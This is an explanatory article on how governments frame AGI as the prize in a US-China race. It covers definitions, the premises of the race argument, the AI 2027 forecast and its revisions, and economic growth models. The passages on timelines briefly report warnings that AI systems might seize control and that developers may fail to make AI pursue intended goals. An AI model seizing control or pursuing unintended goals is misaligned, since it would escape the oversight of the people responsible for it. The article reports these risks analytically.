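# AGI as a prize in great-power competition: how states use the idea to justify their strategies

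## What AGI is and how it came to be seen as a prize

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human in nearly all cognitive domains. Both differ from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Few people doubt that narrow AI has military and commercial value. Some go much further with AGI and claim that the first country to build it could dominate all the others, perhaps permanently.

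That claim now shapes how governments plan, above all in the United States and mostly with China in mind. American officials and executives have used it to argue for export controls on chips, for lighter regulation of AI companies and for a government crash programme to build AGI.

### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary widely in how much they require. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a demanding one, under which an AGI is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and domain, and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. A system that did first-rate mathematics but planned badly would not meet this definition.

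*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a lower standard, which is to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper tests for this by giving AI systems the kinds of test batteries that psychologists give to people and combining the results into a score, where 100 per cent means AGI. This standard is harder to meet than it looks, because a system has to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the models tested in 2024 and 2025 did well on knowledge but failed because they did poorly on some basic faculties, including long-term memory. Those models are now out of date, so the result is better evidence about how the test works than about where AI stands at the end of 2026.

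Other definitions are economic. Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, lists the automation of the most valuable human labour among the term's current meanings, and recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super useful term" because the meanings vary so much. A system with poor long-term memory might still do most paid office work, and would then meet the economic definition but not the psychological one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human cognition as a standard altogether, arguing that it is not general in any meaningful way.

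There is no agreed point at which a state would have won a race to AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about what the term means. Under different definitions, the United States and China could both correctly claim to have reached AGI first.

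Specialists do not agree on a definition of AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor used their own definition. Most of these describe a system that performs a broad range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The contributors had no common definition of the race either. Several described a competition to reach a weapon capability that AGI would make possible, but did not specify the weapon.

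The American government has since made the vocabulary harder to follow. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order attaches the new name to the old statutory definition of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by humans, which on its face includes a spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, responded that Congress would keep the term for models at or near the usual, much higher bar.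 Readers of federal documents from late 2026 therefore have to check whether "Super Intelligence" means a machine beyond human ability or ordinary software.

### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a race to AGI, but they first set out the case for one with some care. In their usage, a state races when its decisions about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) serve mainly to reach AGI faster than anyone else. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

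1. AGI, or some comparably powerful AI, is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

It follows that, without stronger reasons to the contrary, the state should not slow its own frontier AI through regulation or voluntary restraint, and should try to slow its rivals.

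The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". AGI would supposedly give a state this lead by doing most or all human work. Large numbers of AGI systems working together could speed up research and production, and the state could turn the resulting overwhelming economic and technological superiority into military superiority.

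Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term, as the forum post *counter considerations on ai arms races* notes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", which is a weaker condition. A state can be militarily superior to its rivals for decades without being able to dictate to them, especially if they hold nuclear weapons, so superiority alone does not support an argument that depends on domination.

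These premises are easy to find in public debate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a short passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly found readers in American policy circles. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", which is the second premise. He also claims that the survival of the free world is at stake, a dramatic form of the third, and that China "isn't at all out of the game yet", which comes close to the fourth.

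The argument is about national self-interest. A moral argument for racing would also need the claim that the world as a whole does much better if this state wins.

### What happens when a premise fails

Each premise supplies something that the others cannot. The first, that AGI is near, makes the race urgent, because if AGI is far off, a lead today may be worthless by the time it arrives. Something like this loss of urgency has happened in American policy. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. For officials who agree with him, winning means that the world runs on American technology, which weakens the case for keeping American chips from China. Officials still talk of a "race", but the policy that the word was used to support has been reversed.

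If the second premise is false, AI still brings large benefits and a state would still rather lead than follow. But losing is no longer a catastrophe, because the winner cannot dominate everyone else and the others may catch up. The third premise is the strongest. Even a rival with no wish to spread dictatorship would be a grave threat if it had the power to do as it liked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not dispute this, but they do dispute the second and fourth premises. If no rival is racing, they argue, a state has no urgent need to race.

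Small doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a minister gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, provided the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A supporter of racing can reply that 41 per cent is ample when the alternative is permanent subjection. That is fair if racing has few drawbacks. But if racing raises the risk of war, or of AI systems that nobody can control, the minister can't decide on the size of the prize alone and has to weigh one possible disaster against another.

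The premises are also connected. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, would bring AGI closer and could also open a wide gap between the leader and everyone else. Whether someone expects an intelligence explosion may therefore affect how plausible they find the first two premises.

### Racing and ordinary competition

States compete over many technologies without believing that any state will win outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that "there is no GDP race", since no level of output ends the competition between countries to be richer than their rivals. They count AI rivalry as a race only if reaching some goal would end it, and the only such goal they see is a decisive strategic advantage.

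In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such goal. The contest to reach the Moon ended when someone landed there, but they find no equivalent in AI, where capabilities accumulate and knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and disclosed little about its methods. Competitors still learned from it that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. On this view, an American lead is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other global industry. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, had similarly argued that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon, so there would be many AI arms races rather than one.

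Arbel and Tokson allow for exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also grant that AI which improves itself could in principle produce a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns to prevent it. Much of the disagreement over whether the AI race has a finish line is therefore about whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion.

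Even if AI can give a state a decisive advantage, reaching AGI first may not be enough to secure it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state's power over its rivals may depend only on how far ahead it is, so that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing tend to assume instead that reaching a particular level gives a state power over everyone below it. If only the size of the lead matters, a country that reached AGI a few months before its rival would gain very little.

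Political language blurs what the prize is. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance", but the rewards it names are the power to set technical standards and broad economic and military benefits. None of these is final, and a country can hold a larger or smaller share of them, as it can with any major technology.

### Where the idea came from

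Bostrom's 2014 concept did not refer to any particular country. The national rivalry had other origins and at first concerned AI in general. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By 2019, when CNAS published *Killer Apps*, that view was common in the world's capitals, and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. In these accounts, neither the 2030 target nor Putin's remark mentioned AGI.

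Americans reacted quickly to the Chinese plan. Transformer, a publication on AI, describes the reactions of people and organisations with something to sell or protect. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, described the moment as a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Sam Altman had gone further in 2017, according to the *New Yorker*. He told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, which one official concluded was a sales pitch.

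Transformer's history discloses a potential conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the policy work that the article describes. The article documents real commercial motives, but these do not show that the speakers were insincere, let alone wrong.

Talk of an AI race drew criticism almost from the start. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the rhetoric of a race as a danger distinct from a race itself. Both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and both could make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, because companies were already competing for a small pool of talent and China had declared its ambitions. They wanted researchers to describe the rush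 to build powerful AI in other ways that would encourage collaboration.

Bostrom's idea and the national rivalry came together in American policy some years later. According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became popular in Washington's policy circles to think that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would hold lasting dominance.

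### How a forecast becomes a licence for policy

Nobody has built a machine that gives its owner world domination, so the race argument rests on a prediction. Two ideas from international relations help explain how governments can act on a prediction before anyone knows whether it is true.

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose a country worried about falling behind builds an enormous computing centre as a precaution. Its rival cannot see what runs inside, so it prepares for the worst by building its own. Officials in the first country then cite the second centre as proof that the race was real all along. Both countries end up less secure than before, even though neither wanted domination.

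AI lends itself to this kind of spiral. Satellites can photograph planes and missiles, but AI capability is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think a rival is about to achieve, so even a technically impossible first strike could provoke a preventive attack if enough people feared it. The fourth premise of the race argument can therefore help make itself true, because a state that acts as though its rival were racing gives the rival a reason to start. Arbel and Tokson even write that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma.

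The other idea is securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Scholars treat this as an act performed by speaking, and it works only if the audience accepts it. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives the example of European firms that rely on Chinese AI hardware. The firms see this as a matter of price and performance, but the United States has framed it as a security threat, which would move it from ordinary trade regulation to emergency measures. The Europeans decide whether to accept that framing, and their commercial ties and good experience with the equipment give them reasons not to.

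Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is one observer's impression, and a threat can be real even if people also use it to get things done. AGI adds a threat that nobody can yet inspect. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the term is so vague and its promises so distant that they are nearly impossible to check now, and that this keeps investment and political attention flowing. The paper draws on statements and documents from the people building AGI and does not test how investors or officials responded, so it is better evidence of how vagueness could help the race argument than of how often it has.

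## How soon AGI is expected: the AI 2027 forecast and its rivals

The race argument gets its urgency from the claim that AGI is near. The best-known forecast of when it will arrive, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes a scenario in which AI goes from unreliable office assistant to superintelligence in under three years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, has since moved its dates later, then earlier, then much earlier.

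### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever laboratory is ahead. OpenBrain builds its models mainly to help with AI research. They become good at coding early, partly because a computer can constantly check whether their programs work. By early 2026 the company's algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help, so a year of work yields 18 months of progress. The resulting models are better at research, which speeds up the next round.

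In the AI 2027 forecast, this loop turns into an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on a co-author's blog, Astral Codex Ten, predicts that AI will pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, with most of the economy automated by about 2029.

China is central to the scenario. In mid-2026, American export controls have left it with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is six months behind the leading American one. Alarmed, the Chinese leader starts to nationalise AI research and gives almost half of the country's AI computing power to a single collective. China later steals the leading American model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, and stays nearly level. The American government makes its own AI companies something like defence contractors. Each government then cuts corners on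 safety because it fears the other.

AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows, and says it recommends neither. The scenario supports the race argument only in part. AGI is near and immensely powerful in the story, but theft wipes out most of the American lead, and the race makes disaster more likely.

Vice President JD Vance reportedly told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the AI 2027 scenario. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance wondered whether China would pause as well. By November 2026 the defence press was covering the idea of superintelligence within a year, in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) for Defense One. Officials and officers were therefore hearing the forecast, but this is not evidence that it changed any decision.

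### How the authors' dates moved

The title "AI 2027" misled many readers. The forecasters thought 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which each of them gave it a 50 per cent chance, ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, because that year may itself have only, say, a 15 per cent chance.

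In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the group had pushed back its forecast and now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. A month later, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the leap from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

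The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. The group's main milestone at this stage was the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They relied mostly on "time horizons", a measure from the non-profit METR of how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. On this measure, new models had kept up the fast growth of the previous two years. Kokotajlo's shift was also partly a matter of judgement. He had assumed that an automated coder must handle tasks that take a person three years, but cut this to one year because a new model had impressed him.

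In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating from time horizons, coding speed and company revenue gave him much the same date each time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

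The scenario was least accurate about politics. It predicted how fast AI would improve better than how a rival government would respond. Its mid-2026 chapter is titled "China Wakes Up", but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that this had apparently not happened, since there was no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects or prioritized computing power for them. The estimates of China's share of compute and of how far it trailed the leader still looked reasonable.

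The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only an even chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

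These dates are estimates of how soon AGI could arrive if nobody deliberately slows development. A government that treats 2027 as fixed overlooks how its own decisions could change the timing.

### The evidence behind the November revision

The biggest reason for the revision was a study of Anthropic by METR, which spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

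Both figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them.

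Lifland and colleagues translated the result into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4 per cent. They then extended several trends, and continuing the recent rate of progress in a straight line produced a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Anthropic's figures on automation pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI sped them up pointed to mid-2028. The agreement is again weaker evidence than it seems, because the key inputs came from Anthropic. The group also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

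Anthropic's automation figures were two months old by then. In September, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed ways for the public to track how much AI research is done by AI itself. It estimated that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

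The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore relying on its own product to measure that product's importance. This possible bias casts less doubt on the rise since February than on the level itself, unless the grading also became more generous. The share of tasks also does not measure the speed of research, which may increase only a little if the remaining 74 per cent includes the slow steps, such as choosing what to study.

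In another internal Anthropic experiment, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude competed with human researchers to choose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. His main objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR studied only how far AI automates AI research. The report should not change the mind of someone who expects AI to stall for lack of data in other fields, where results are slow and hard to grade.

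He also doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In one published model, doubling experimental compute from its usual level would by itself multiply the overall pace by 1.24.

The dispute is partly about how to ask people about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company would sooner fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of the team's headcount they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40 per cent. On the same assumptions, this implies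 a gain of about 1.3 times for each researcher and only 10 to 12 per cent for overall progress. That comparison understates the gain from AI, because GPT-5.2 is itself a capable assistant, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. Still, the gap between 12 times and 1.3 times shows that the self-reports are weak evidence.

He also argues that automated research has not yet given any laboratory a lead that others cannot overcome, which bears on the value of reaching AGI first. Google DeepMind seemed to have dropped out of the leading group in mid-2026, then released models that closed much of the visible gap within about six months. It did so even though, by its own measurements, it appears to get less help from AI in its research than Anthropic does. A laboratory could still have an insurmountable lead if it is holding back better models.

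### Other people's dates

Older forecasts from the wider field put AGI later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to Rendall and colleagues, the respondents together gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and a 10 per cent chance that it would do so by 2027. The field therefore already considered the date in the AI Futures scenario unlikely but possible.

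The answers depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the 50 per cent date was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, yet this date was almost 70 years later than the 2047 date for such a machine. Respondents may have been thinking of the practical obstacles to replacing people, though the question was only about feasibility. An official who quotes "2047" as the experts' view has picked one of two answers from the same people. Publishing AI research also does not make someone good at forecasting it, and the survey came before the coding agents that drove the revisions of 2026.

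The heads of the laboratories give much earlier dates. When the AI 2027 scenario came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic said it expected the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. In August 2026, at the start of that range, Claude still did no measured research task without human involvement. Sam Altman's date is for an automated AI researcher, a narrower goal than AGI. According to the Irish Examiner, he said in October 2025 that OpenAI's internal goal was to have one by March 2028, but that it might fail.

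In November 2026, many people outside the companies revised their forecasts, which Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems might be able to seize control within 6 to 12 months. Others did not change their forecasts. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo later that month, gave 2040 as his median for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He nonetheless put the chance of an intelligence explosion that outstrips every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 per cent.

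A sceptic in this debate therefore sees a one-in-five chance of the most dramatic outcome within about two years. This disagreement is much narrower than the one between forecasts of 2027 and 2047.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by then. AI had not reached that level, and no new model had brought a very large jump. But the length of the tasks AI could manage had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days, or seven months, over the longer run. By mid-2026 the usual estimate was four months. At that rate task length grows eightfold in a year, compared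 with a little more than threefold under the older trend, so forecasts that extended the older trend were soon too cautious.

### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

Laboratory heads benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon, because early dates help them raise money and get attention in Washington. Belsunces Gonçalves links this to venture capital, which funds companies with no immediate profit based on a story about how they will remake the future. A story about AGI also makes it seem that little time is left to invest.

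Laboratory heads have an incentive to announce early dates for AGI, but their forecasts can still be informative. For example, an official might give AGI by 2030 a 30 per cent chance. She thinks a laboratory head would be 90 per cent likely to announce early dates if AGI were that close, and 60 per cent likely if it were not, because the incentive exists in both cases. Hearing the announcement should raise her estimate to about 39 per cent. If she thinks the announcement is equally likely in both cases, her estimate should stay at 30 per cent. How much to discount a forecast therefore depends on how much less likely the speaker would be to make it if AGI were not close, which identifying a motive does not settle.

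The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about laboratory staff. If nobody at the AI companies believed in automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is some evidence for it. This is fair, but colleagues who share this belief should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence when they see the same internal results and hold shares in the same company.

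Interested parties' measurements should be treated differently from their predictions, because a steady exaggeration distorts the level of a figure much more than its growth. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* accepts that employees probably overestimate the speedup, but says this would explain the rise only if their bias had also grown. The bias may have grown, since enthusiasm for a new model can spread through an office. Asking staff what they would give up to keep the tool, as OpenAI did, reduces this risk, and letting outsiders publish the evidence in full would be better still.

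Forecasters can have political as well as financial interests in the dates they give. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and a date of 2027 makes that case more pressing. But it has also published its methods, graded its own predictions and moved its dates later in response to evidence, even though this made the title of its best-known work, AI 2027, look outdated. That record is a reason to be less suspicious of its forecasts than of those from someone who names a year and never revisits it.

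### How the date changes the strategy

The date matters mainly because policies take time to work. Suppose cutting off a rival's supply of advanced chips sets it back three years, after which it can make good substitutes. If AGI arrives within those three years, the restriction may decide who gets it first. If AGI arrives in 2040, the advantage will be long gone, and the rival will have a chip industry it might not otherwise have built. A crash programme has the same weakness, because it gathers money and talent for a short effort that no country can keep up for decades.

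Investment in education is more useful if AGI is decades away. A child who starts school in 2027 will leave university in the mid-2040s, too late for the AI Futures Project's dates but just in time for those in the 2023 survey. A long horizon also favours diffusion, the spread of AI through ordinary firms and public services, because the country that uses each generation of AI best has many years to benefit from it. American officials who reject the idea that AGI is imminent accordingly put more weight on selling American technology abroad. New power stations and grid connections take years to build, but they are useful on either timeline because data centres need electricity both to train the first AGI and to run everyday software.

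Few governments can safely plan for one date. A minister who accepted Erdil's numbers would see about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and an even chance that full automation comes only after 2040. Those odds justify preparing for an early explosion without staking everything on a sprint. Forecasts also change faster than policy can. Kokotajlo's forecast shifted by more than a year between August and November 2026, while a chip factory or a power station takes several years from decision to opening.

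A short timeline does not by itself favour racing. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that "time is short" and concluded that democracies must keep the lead, partly by governing the supply chain for chips. Lifland and colleagues expect AGI just as soon but want a pause followed by an international agreement. They believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. If they are right, hurrying would give the United States a dangerous system and little or no lead. Erdil and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts for AGI are far apart, agreed in their debate that the United States should stop antagonising China if the world is likely to need a treaty on superintelligence.

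## How AGI could turn into economic and military power

To dominate its rivals, the first country to build AGI must turn that software into wealth and weapons before they catch up. Advocates of racing to build AGI usually expect the wealth to come first, but even that step is disputed. Published estimates of how much AI could add to annual economic growth range from about 0.1 to almost 30 percentage points.

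### The case for explosive growth

Economic growth today depends on people, and no economy can double its skilled workforce in a year. AGI would loosen that limit, because a company could add workers by buying more computers. Some of the extra output would pay for more computers, and the cycle would repeat. AGI could also do research, which would improve the machines.

*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, describes this cycle in three steps. First, spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Effective compute then automates tasks, starting with the easiest. Finally, people, machines and automated labour produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI. GATE's key assumption is that enough compute eventually automates every task. It gives no single growth forecast because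 users choose the inputs, including how much compute full automation takes.

Epoch AI's GATE model could overstate the speed of automation because it leaves out shortages of training data and the difficulty of automating physical work. It also leaves out AI's help with research outside AI, which could make its growth estimates too low. The biggest gap for the race argument is that GATE assumes a single benevolent planner runs the whole economy, so it cannot show one country pulling ahead of another.

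William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, concentrate on research. They expect "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" (quoted in Rendall et al.) if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. Economic growth might not keep pace, but if it did, a century of growth at 2 per cent a year would become a decade of growth at about 22 per cent a year. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of the AI researchers asked gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

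*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains when automated research would speed itself up. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but each one also adds to the automated research workforce. Progress accelerates if r, a measure of the balance between these effects, is above 1. The paper uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those values, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. This holds only if no other bottleneck appears. One could, since AI has relied heavily on internet data and expert demonstrations, which extra automated researchers may not be able to supply.

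The highest of these forecasts is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as expecting growth of 30 per cent a year or more, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year", and interprets this as a forecast for the end of the decade or sooner. In another scenario it compares, growth rises gradually from about 2 per cent to 18 per cent by 2045.

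The American government has not estimated how large the gains from AGI would be. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, accepts that AI able to do every human task would cause explosive economic growth, but it mostly analyses narrow AI.

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes tests for whether explosive economic growth is coming. Nordhaus argues that the answer depends mainly on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs to production. If it replaces them easily, signs such as a rising share of income going to the owners of capital should appear in the national accounts well before growth takes off. From the data he had, he concluded that a singularity was not near. Because those data predate ChatGPT, his tests are now more useful than that conclusion.

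### Why growth could stay slow

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) takes this observation from an article by Charles Jones of Stanford University. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

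Jones's explanation is that production has "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model on this idea. Its key assumption concerns the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set it well below 1. When σ is 0.5, for example, two equally important tasks, A and B, produce

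output = 2 / (1/A + 1/B).

If A and B both equal 1, output is 1. If AI raises A tenfold, output rises only to 1.8. Even with unlimited A, output cannot exceed 2, because people still do B at the old pace. The ceiling is lower when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19 per cent.

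Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American history and used it to project future growth. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for the record of which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic". In its survey of the field, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that other economists have built models in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, provided automation moves fast enough.

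Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, used a simpler method that multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the savings on each. In April 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.55 per cent in total over ten years. In an October 2026 interview, cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, but said firms were still slow to adopt them. In a July 2026 essay, republished in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he still expected AI to be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely within ten years.

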